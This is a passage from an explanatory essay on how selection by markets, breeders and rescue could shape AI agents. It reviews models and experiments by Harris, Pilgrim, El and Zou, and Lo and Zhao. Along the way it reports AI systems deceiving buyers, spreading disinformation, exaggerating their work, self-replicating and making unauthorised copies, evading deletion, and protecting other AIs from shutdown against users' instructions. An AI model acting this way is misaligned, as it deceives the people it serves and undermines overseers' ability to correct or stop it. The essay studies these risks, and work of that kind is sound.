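The best-known evidence that they do comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and chose which item to buy or recommend. A small group of people made the same choices for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the AI-written description.

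| Items | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text | People, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is very large, but only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not shoppers. The comparison also assumes that a better description would appeal to people as much as to models.

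Kin selection would lead a model to favour its own family over other models, and these results show little sign of that. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether models especially liked their own writing. He found an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a stake in the question, but his numbers come from the original public data. His findings suggest that models share a taste for AI prose, which would also benefit a person who had a chatbot write their advertisement.

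Other tests do find some favouritism within families. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own versions to those of two other models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference between their own versions and other models'. Telling a model to ignore where a résumé came from, or letting several models vote, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 per cent.

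Żatuchin also reviews later work on models that grade text. Awuni and colleagues found that models raised the scores of other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of texts of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the alternative.

When models are told who wrote a text, the preference can reverse. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 13 models and 556 people to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's imitations. The models chose the AI version 49 per cent of the time without labels, 30 per cent with correct labels, and 64 per cent when the labels were swapped. Calling a text human gave it an advantage of 34 percentage points among models, compared with 14 among people. If the models were loyal to other AIs, they should have favoured the texts labelled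 as AI.

Evidence on how agents choose and protect other agents is more limited. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with a conscientious personality mostly chose partners with different personalities. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another AI from shutdown, against their users' instructions. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the cause is either "AI solidarity" or a general aversion to harming other agents. Such a general aversion could also cover people, so this behaviour does not establish that the models value AIs more than people.

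These preferences didn't evolve by helping a model's relatives, but they could still influence which agents spread. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which AI agents gradually come to trade mainly with each other because they prefer AI-written offers. People would then lose customers, and therefore some of the bargaining power that protects them. Competition might correct this, since an agent that passes over a better human offer loses money. The economist Gary Becker made that argument about prejudiced employers. But Laurito and colleagues point to later economic models in which discrimination persists because markets work imperfectly.

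### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Humans and AI agents might come to share a fate even if they are not kin. Mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now reproduce with the cell that contains them, so a mitochondrion that killed its host would usually lose its own chance to reproduce. Biologists call such a merger a major evolutionary transition in individuality, because selection starts to act on the combination as a unit.

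Rainey proposes that people and AI could merge in a similar way. Everyone would carry a personal AI device, and a law or custom would require parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Person-AI pairs would then vary, leave offspring that resemble them and succeed at different rates, so selection could act on the pair. An AI that helped its user raise more children would leave more copies of itself. Selection could therefore favour AIs that help humans even though r is zero, because an AI could spread only through the family it served.

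That restriction would be very hard to maintain. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units only if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up none from anyone else later. AI would need a similar rule, but software spreads easily between strangers. Suppose an AI's user has two children in 30 years. If the AI can spread only through the family, it leaves two copies. If it also attracts one new user a year, it leaves 32, and selection will mostly favor AIs that appeal to strangers.

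Even if the rule held, whatever increased the number of descendants would spread. An AI could do this by steering its user towards early marriage and a large family, whether or not the user wanted either. Rainey also worries that a government or religious group could alter what passes from parent to child. Whoever controlled the copying could shape behaviour for generations.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) also considers businesses. A firm might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit new people there. The new firm would resemble its parent, so firms could evolve as combinations of people and AI. Rainey expects these firms to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Such a firm gives people less protection than a family would, because it can reproduce without its current employees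 and hire others.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a merger imagined by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg, in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg does not think such a change is necessarily a threat, because the parts also lost autonomy in earlier evolutionary transitions, which produced more complex and stable organisms. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what else such a combination would need to be a single mind, since selection could act on the pair even if it were not one.

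In 2023 Rainey called mergers of this kind "imminently realizable". His later paper sets out what a merger would require, but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict one. Rainey also warns that creating AI would not entitle humans to be in charge. The ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and humans could end up in the same essential but subordinate position. Selection would not favour an AI that starved the people it needed to reproduce, but that protection would last only until the AI found another way to spread. Even while the AI still needed people, selection could favour one that left them very little freedom.

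## When people choose which AI agents spread

The red bacteria in the well experiment survived because the researchers preferred yellow wells. People could similarly copy the AI agents that treat people well and delete the rest. Suppose again that half of a hundred agents are helpers, and that a helper normally leaves one successor and a non-helper 1.2. If people run enough extra copies to give each helper 1.5 successors, the next generation contains 75 helpers and 60 others. The helpers' share rises from 50 to about 56 per cent, instead of falling to about 45.

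This kind of breeder selection could protect even people who have nothing to trade, because people reward helpful agents by copying them. But this only works if people control the copying and copy the right agents. Most of the debate so far has been about control.

### What dog breeding shows

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers every kind of selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody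 chooses.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are clearly domesticated, because developers decide which models to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. An AI system that copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, would have "gone feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among such systems would be very dangerous.

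A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. The result depends on which traits people select for, and Hendrycks expects competition to make them choose the wrong ones.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers, who care about safety, and flying has become much less dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. An AI agent might do harm that nobody notices, or harm people who never chose to use it.

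Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft do, and that its developers understand it less well. They answer that early plant breeders did not understand how their crops worked internally either. Those breeders selected for traits they could observe, and their potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich conclude that opacity makes AI harder to control but does not make it selfish. That is correct, but an AI that is hard to control can harm people without being selfish, just as a poisonous potato can.

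They also consider an AI that works out what its breeders want and pretends to be docile. They argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the example cannot explain how breeding would make AI selfish. This answers one version of the worry, but deception can spread without a selfish motive. If a model habitually exaggerates how well it has done its work, and this pleases whoever decides what to copy, the habit will spread with the model.

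### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks had neglected human choice. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he asked for a formal model with two additions.

People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. They already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and Cowen doubted that many people want ruthless assistants.

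Second, people can offer AIs principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for its results when nobody can observe its effort. A tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent, for example, keeps everything he grows beyond it, so he has reason to work hard even if the landlord never visits. Cowen notes that such contracts might work perfectly with AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk would work too little, though still a fair amount, and people might stop investing in any that did nothing.

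Cowen was right that a prediction about selection should include the people who do the selecting, but both of his additions depend on what those people can observe. An AI can please someone without benefiting them, and a tenant farmer on a short lease can exhaust the soil before the landlord finds out. The farmer at least has savings to lose if he fails, but an AI agent with no property could not pay for a disaster, so the contract would have to bind its owner.

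### Whether people would keep control

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident that people would stay in charge. Their paper *Evolvable AI* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, contrasts breeder scenarios with ecosystem scenarios, in which human control erodes and selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

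They argue in part that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is largely what keeps people in control of other species. In its summary *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

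Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades. These programs now far outplay any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not bring a desire for freedom. But chess skill is useless outside chess, whereas an agent selected for writing software and operating computers is acquiring the skills it would need to copy itself. Selection for ability could therefore make an agent better able to escape without giving it any reason to try.

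Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, meaning one whose numerical weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform might then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that this still counts as breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks having a variety of breeders makes AIs less likely to all evolve in the same selfish direction. If some people breed addictive AIs, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes. Boudry seems right about how to classify these cases, but tobacco is a domesticated plant and it still harmed smokers.

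Both sides agree that imperfect control is dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, opens with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two and finds both halves fetching water. Evolution would make matters worse, because the brooms that best avoided the axe would leave the most successors. Suppose there are a million runaway copies of an AI and a thousand copies of a variant that hides better. Each attempt to remove them deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of the hiders. If both multiply equally fast between attempts, the hiders will be as common as the ordinary copies after three attempts.

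Boudry argued in a July 2026 PNAS commentary that AI is still far from this situation. He had already examined one of the most advanced examples in *Evolvable AI*, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. He counts it as breeding because people chose the tests that determine which versions reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can fail even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the developer then runs a million copies that each do one task a day, about ten will fail disastrously every day.

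Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. These experiments weaken Boudry's case for domestication, which depends on people controlling reproduction.

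The two sides ended the exchange closer than their titles suggest. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge AI by its visible traits and that this carries some risk. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In the earlier essay, he wrote that such agents seem bound to be released eventually, by accident or malice, and would be very hard to eradicate. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely. The two sides disagree mainly about how close an ecosystem scenario is and how bad it would be.

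Boudry expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt feral ones. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts, and a feral AI running on stolen computing power might not need people. He also mentions an exception, that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, which fits the case better. He replies that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people, so his optimism depends on the domesticated ones staying capable and loyal.

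Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell when a system is becoming able to evolve. They would check five things:

- whether it can copy itself or create new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls favour some versions over others;
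- whether it has access to resources such as the internet and cloud computing.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each agent's lineage and prevent it from acquiring cloud computing by itself. An agent could have all five properties and still be under breeder selection if a person approved every copy. The list identifies where such approval is needed but gives no criteria for deciding which copies to approve.

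### A model in which deception pays

Kenneth Harris's model comes close to what Cowen asked for. In it, AIs design their own successors, but people decide which ones get computing power. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines a program's fitness f as the computing power that people give to its descendants. If program m proposes program n as its successor with probability Qₙₘ, the amount of n in the next generation is

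yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the current amount of program m, before adjusting for any limit on the total. People control f but not Q, the proposals that the programs make.

Because of this division of control, people might prefer one program but end up mostly with another's descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but can design only successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. Starting from one unit each, A's lineage grows to 2 units and stops there. B's lineage grows to 1.5 units, then 2.25, then 3.4, and overtakes A's in the second generation. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth per generation its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

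Average fitness does not have to rise in the model, because if every AI can only design something worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose. Harris rules this out by assuming that each program has at least some fixed chance of proposing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any program can reach. Locked copies cannot deteriorate, so the fittest of them keep multiplying faster than everything else.

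Harris then divides fitness into a part that comes from real usefulness u and a part that comes from deception d:

f = f_u(u) + f_d(d)

Suppose a program can gain at most 10 units of computing power from usefulness and at most 2 from deception, and that programs can get arbitrarily close to both limits at once. The maximum fitness is then 12. Since average fitness approaches 12 and usefulness can supply at most 10, deception has to supply the other 2. Selection therefore maximises both usefulness and deception.

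Deceptive programs can quickly displace honest ones that are equally useful. If half the population is honest, with a fitness of 10, and half is deceptive, with a fitness of 12, the honest share falls to about 14 per cent after ten generations and 2.5 per cent after twenty. People control all the computing power throughout and keep choosing the programs that seem best to them, so the programs are fully domesticated in Boudry's terms.

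However, Harris has to assume that a program can be maximally useful and maximally deceptive at the same time, and he points out that this need not be true. If deceiving people took so much effort that usefulness earned 7 units instead of 10, the deceptive program would have a fitness of 9 and the honest one would win. The people in the model also never change how they choose in response to what the AIs do. If they found out about the deception and cut the program's computing power, deception would reduce its fitness. The model therefore shows that human control is not enough to prevent deception, but not that deception would spread wherever people choose.

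Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs reproduce. Programs might still exploit flaws in a test, but selection would no longer favour the ability to deceive human judges. He adds that if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, people would not be safe even when nearly all the others had close to the highest possible fitness.

### An experiment with two markets

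An objective test can also reward the wrong thing, as Pilgrim and colleagues showed in their simulated arithmetic market. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

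Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer they submitted, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

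With the fines, an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the token market, it had to use at most 100 tokens, and agents used about 300 at the start. The researchers never told the agents how payment worked, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so they could not have planned to exploit the rules.

The random-replacement control had no payments or bankruptcies, and the researchers replaced two agents each round. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

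| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Fining errors produced accurate agents, which supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. A customer who could check every answer and punish mistakes would get the benefit they wanted. But charging for tokens produced agents that were nearly always wrong. Models usually do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selecting against long answers therefore meant selecting against correct ones too. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

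Accuracy also rose under random replacement, so rewriting the prompts may account for some of the improvement under fines. But final accuracy was significantly higher with fines, and the comparison may understate their effect, because random replacement introduced two rewritten prompts a round while fines introduced fewer than one. The greater token use under fines, however, could have been due to chance.

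The collapse in the token market is more convincing, because accuracy fell to 10 per cent even though any bias in the rewriting seems to have raised it. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened when agents were replaced at random.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents did not trade with one another. A real customer would also stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Cases in which nobody checks are more worrying. For example, a company might switch to a cheaper agent for summarising medical records and not notice for months that it leaves out allergies. Boudry argues that the harm from badly bred AI comes from human intentions, but nobody in this case would have intended the omission.

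### Winning over an audience

Buyers often judge an agent by how it presents itself or its work. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for approval in simulated markets, elections and social media. Success came with more misconduct in all three:

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
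| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The reported increases are relative, so they do not show how common the misconduct was. A rise of 188.6 per cent could mean from one false post in a hundred to three, or from ten to 29. The figures also do not prove that lying caused the gains. Lying might only have accompanied something else that audiences liked, as inaccuracy accompanied short answers in the arithmetic market. But this makes little difference to the people affected, because training for approval increased the deception either way.

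The sales example also shows that the person who chooses an AI may not be the person it talks to. A company that buys the model that is better at selling gets 6.3 per cent more sales, so it may have good reason to keep the model and use it more widely, even though the deception harms its customers.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that bid against each other for contracts. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and private descriptions of what two rival agents could do. The agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent adapted individually, so no population evolved through copying, but a client who hired and copied the winners would have spread the deceptive instructions.

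Bidding makes deception easy because the client has to choose before seeing any work. People choose better when they experience the results, if they know who produced them. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people, in small groups that included bots based on a language model, exchanged messages and then selected partners. The bots behaved more generously than the humans, but people did not favour them when their identity was hidden. People often attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and the humans' behaviour to bots.

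When the researchers labelled the bots, people at first chose them less often. But as people learned how each type of partner behaved, they gradually came to choose bots more often than humans. This is encouraging evidence that people can overcome an initial prejudice and reward agents that treat them well. Without labels, people could not learn which kind of partner had been kind to them, so a generous agent might gain little from its generosity.

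The bots did not evolve in response to people's choices, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stayed generous if they had. If people had copied the bots they chose, selection would have favoured bots that attracted partners with warm messages and then gave slightly less. How far giving fell would have depended on how soon partners noticed.

### What buyers can reward

Suppose an agent that exaggerates gains g in extra business each time the buyer fails to notice, and loses L each time the buyer does. If buyers notice with probability k, honesty spreads when

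k × L > (1 − k) × g, or k > g/(g + L)

With g = 2 and L = 10, honesty spreads only if buyers catch more than one exaggeration in six. Someone who buys a program can run it and will probably catch more than that, but someone who buys investment advice may not learn for twenty years whether it was good. If buyers catch only one in ten, L has to exceed 18 for honesty to spread.

People who use an agent for company or comfort are even harder to protect, because being pleased is a large part of what they are buying. A lonely man may recommend the agent that tells him he is right to avoid his family. A larger penalty for detected lies would not help, because he does not realize that the exchange is bad for him.

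Independent testing can raise k for everyone. If a laboratory checks an agent on thousands of medical questions and publishes the results, patients do not have to discover its mistakes themselves. Product guarantees and liability laws raise L. Both kinds of measure can make breeder selection work much better than it would if buyers acted alone, although developers may still select for whatever the laboratory tests.

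Better information for the buyer does not protect anybody else, however. Suppose a landlord can choose an agent that earns him an extra x by frightening tenants into paying charges they do not owe, and that this costs the tenants h. The landlord knows exactly what the agent does. Let a be the weight he gives to the tenants' losses, and l the share of those losses that the law makes him pay. He prefers the honest agent when

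(a + l) × h > x

If x is 1 and h is 10, a and l together have to exceed 0.1. A landlord with some sympathy for his tenants would meet this condition, as would an indifferent one who expected to compensate them for more than a tenth of what they lost. But the tenants don't choose which agent spreads, so if the landlord is indifferent and they cannot sue, his choice favours the agent that cheats them.

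Competition among landlords could help if tenants could move, because a landlord known for cheating would lose rent. Where housing is scarce, competition could make things worse, because a landlord who used the honest agent would earn less and might have to sell to one who did not.

Buyers' choices therefore favour agents that benefit people when the buyers are the ones affected, can recognise the benefit and can switch to a better agent. When buyers can judge only by appearances, their choices favour agents that seem beneficial, whether or not they are. When the harm falls on other people, buyers' choices can favour an agent that serves its buyer perfectly but harms everyone else it deals with. None of this settles whether even the best of these agents would care about the people they help.

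Richer buyers also have more influence, since someone who runs a thousand agents has far more effect on what spreads than someone who runs one. A company may also let an AI agent decide which other AI agents to hire. People may still own the company and pay the bills, but selection would then favour whatever that agent rewards, and the owner would have to check its choices to know whether they still matched his own.

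## AI agents that depend on people to survive

People choose which AI agents to copy, and they also keep those agents running by restoring power, replacing broken chips and undoing bad updates. Butler thought machines would be kind to people they needed in this way. In the fullest formal test of his conjecture, Lo and Zhao find that dependence can favour agents that help people, but only while people choose carefully which AI systems to rescue and those systems cannot easily rescue themselves.

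### A model of breakdown and rescue

The model follows lineages through repeated cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. Lo and Zhao call an instance self-directed if it spends everything it earns on running more instances, and aligned if it spends part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. They define alignment only by what an instance does, so an aligned instance need not care about anyone.

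Most cycles are normal, but occasionally a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once because they share weights, data or hardware. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem in September 2026. A single fault in a shared system could stop that many agents.

The model uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that a cycle brings a shock.
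- c is the fraction of its normal growth that an instance gives up by serving people.
- s is the targeting accuracy, meaning the probability that people rescue an aligned instance after a shock. They rescue a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people rescue instances at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of successors that an instance leaves because people rescued it.
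- h_A is AI restoration capacity, the number it leaves after a shock without any human help.

If a self-directed instance leaves m successors in a normal cycle, the average results are as follows.

| | Normal cycle | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

When s is a half, both kinds of instance do equally well after a shock, and the aligned ones do worse the rest of the time. A lineage that enables people to rescue twice as many instances also doubles h_H for its rivals, so it gains no advantage over them, as with the data centres that ten lineages shared equally.

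### Helping as insurance

If people rescue only aligned instances and AI systems cannot repair themselves, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock. One that always helps survives, but grows so slowly between shocks that others overtake it.

The table uses p = 0.02, so a shock comes once in 50 cycles on average, and c = 0.10. It follows five lineages through 49 normal cycles and one shock, assuming each rescued instance leaves one successor. Sizes are given as a percentage of what 49 cycles of growth would have produced without any helping.

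| Instances that serve people | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 14% | 5.4% |
| All | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage with 20 per cent aligned instances does better overall. It gives up 2 per cent of its growth in every normal cycle, but a fifth of it survives the shock. No instance has to plan this, because lineages that happen to mix the two behaviours in roughly this proportion outlast the others.

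Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. If a fraction f of its instances are aligned, that average is

p log(f × h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c. With the numbers above, this is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. Allowing for mistaken rescues and self-repair, Lo and Zhao obtain the aligned share that selection favours whenever s is above a half:

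f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is subtracted because people rescue some self-directed instances by mistake, so those instances get the insurance without helping. The third is subtracted because a lineage that can repair itself needs insurance less.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human rescue (h_A/h_H) | Aligned share |
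|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0 | about 15% |
| about 0.855 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | about 10% |
| 1 | about 0.20 or more | 0% |

These conditions are hard to meet. People who judge an AI system correctly five times out of six get no help, even if AI cannot survive without them. Once a lineage can do about a fifth of what people do to restore it, people get no help even if their judgement is perfect. The conditions become harder to meet as shocks become rarer and as AI systems have to give up more to provide the service.

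### Paying for help, and copies that act alike

People do not have to wait for a disaster to reward an AI system. Suppose they also give instances resources in normal cycles, with the same accuracy s, and that each reward is worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours full alignment when

rB ≥ c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. With s at 0.95 and c at 0.10, B has to be at least 0.11. A smaller B of 0.05 still raises the aligned share from about 15 to 31 per cent. Full alignment also no longer depends on shocks or on AI being unable to repair itself, because helping is advantageous in ordinary times.

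This is the most hopeful result in the paper, and it suggests that regular payment is a much better tool than rescue. But B is measured as a fraction of what the AI earns. If instances began earning ten times as much by trading with each other, a payment that had been 11 per cent of their earnings would be about 1 per cent, and people would have to pay ten times as much for the same effect.

Unlike the payment argument, the insurance argument needs a fifth of the instances to serve people while the other four-fifths do not. This is a weakness because copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose instances all act together. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, their condition for full alignment requires s to be at least 0.994, compared with 0.855 when instances act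 independently. Even with perfect targeting, a lineage would stop helping once its capacity for self-repair passed 0.6 per cent of human capacity.

People also probably would not rescue AI systems selectively. Engineers who fix an outage normally restart every copy of a model, whatever each copy had been doing, and a company has good reason to repair its own product first. People could still favor the more helpful lineages by repairing them faster or more fully. The mathematics is the same if people rescue each lineage in proportion to how often it helps. But someone would have to tell profitable companies to delay repairing their less helpful models.

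### How the incentive wears away

A lineage can spend its earnings on its own backups and repair systems instead of on people. Serving people costs c and brings r × h_H in extra rescue, or rh_H/c per unit spent. With s at 0.95, c at 0.10 and h_H at 1, this return is 9. If a unit spent on self-repair brings more than 9, selection favours moving the whole budget to self-repair, and the aligned share drops from about 15 per cent straight to zero. The lineage still spends about 1.5 per cent of its earnings on protection, but none of that goes to people.

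The incentive can also fade without new technology, because people have more AI instances to look after. If each instance's capacity for self-repair is 2 per cent of what people can do for it, and targeting is perfect, the aligned share is about 18 per cent. If the AI population then grows tenfold while people's total capacity stays the same, each instance gets a tenth as much human help. Its capacity for self-repair now equals 20 per cent of that help, and the aligned share is almost zero.

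Lo and Zhao show that this loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human rescue. If it cannot, the AI population does not grow without limit, and helping may or may not return. In one simulation, helping returned each time shocks had shrunk the AI population. The argument applies to work such as replacing burnt-out chips, where time spent on one machine is not available for another, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

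People may also stop targeting, because finding out which AI systems deserve rescue takes time and money, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results. In the model, some people target and others rescue at random, and children inherit their parents' habit. If everyone benefits equally, the people who target gradually die out, because only they spend time and money on it. If they can keep part of the benefit for themselves, targeting may last, but only once enough people do it.

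In the running example, when people who target make no mistakes and AI cannot repair itself, selection does not favour any helping unless more than 71 per cent of the population targets. If two-thirds of people checked carefully, society would still get nothing in return. Below the threshold, nobody has a selfish reason to start targeting.

This part of the model is less convincing as a prediction, because people don't inherit their opinions about software genetically, and they can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. Still, a government might leave expensive testing to other governments, for the same reason that individuals leave it to each other.

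### Whether some helping is enough

A lineage that serves people 15 per cent of the time may harm them more in the other 85 per cent than it helps them. Lo and Zhao model this by assuming that aligned behaviour raises human population growth, self-directed behaviour lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can strengthen without limit, people survive in the long run only when the good outweighs the harm.

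If one aligned act does as much good as one self-directed act does harm, more than half of AI behaviour has to be aligned for the good to outweigh the harm. If only 15 per cent is aligned, each aligned act has to do nearly six times as much good as a self-directed act does harm. If the aligned share is too low, and AI can outgrow people without needing them to rescue it, human numbers fall towards zero, even if AI systems run excellent hospitals throughout.

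The outcome is different if AI cannot repair itself at all. Fewer people rescue fewer AI instances, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population does less harm, and people recover. In one simulation, AI grows, people decline, AI collapses, people recover and AI starts growing again. Lo and Zhao prove that under their assumptions such an AI population cannot drive human numbers to zero. This is the part of Butler's conjecture that holds up best, but people survive because the AI systems that harm them break down, not because AI becomes kinder. The aligned share stays at 20 per cent throughout the cycle.

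When AI can partly repair itself, the outcome may depend on luck. In another set of simulations, a larger human population can do more to restore AI, so helping people is more worthwhile. The share of AI that is aligned starts below the 32 per cent that people need. If people multiply fast enough, the share rises above that level and both populations flourish. If AI multiplies faster, the human population declines, people's help is worth less, and the aligned share falls further.

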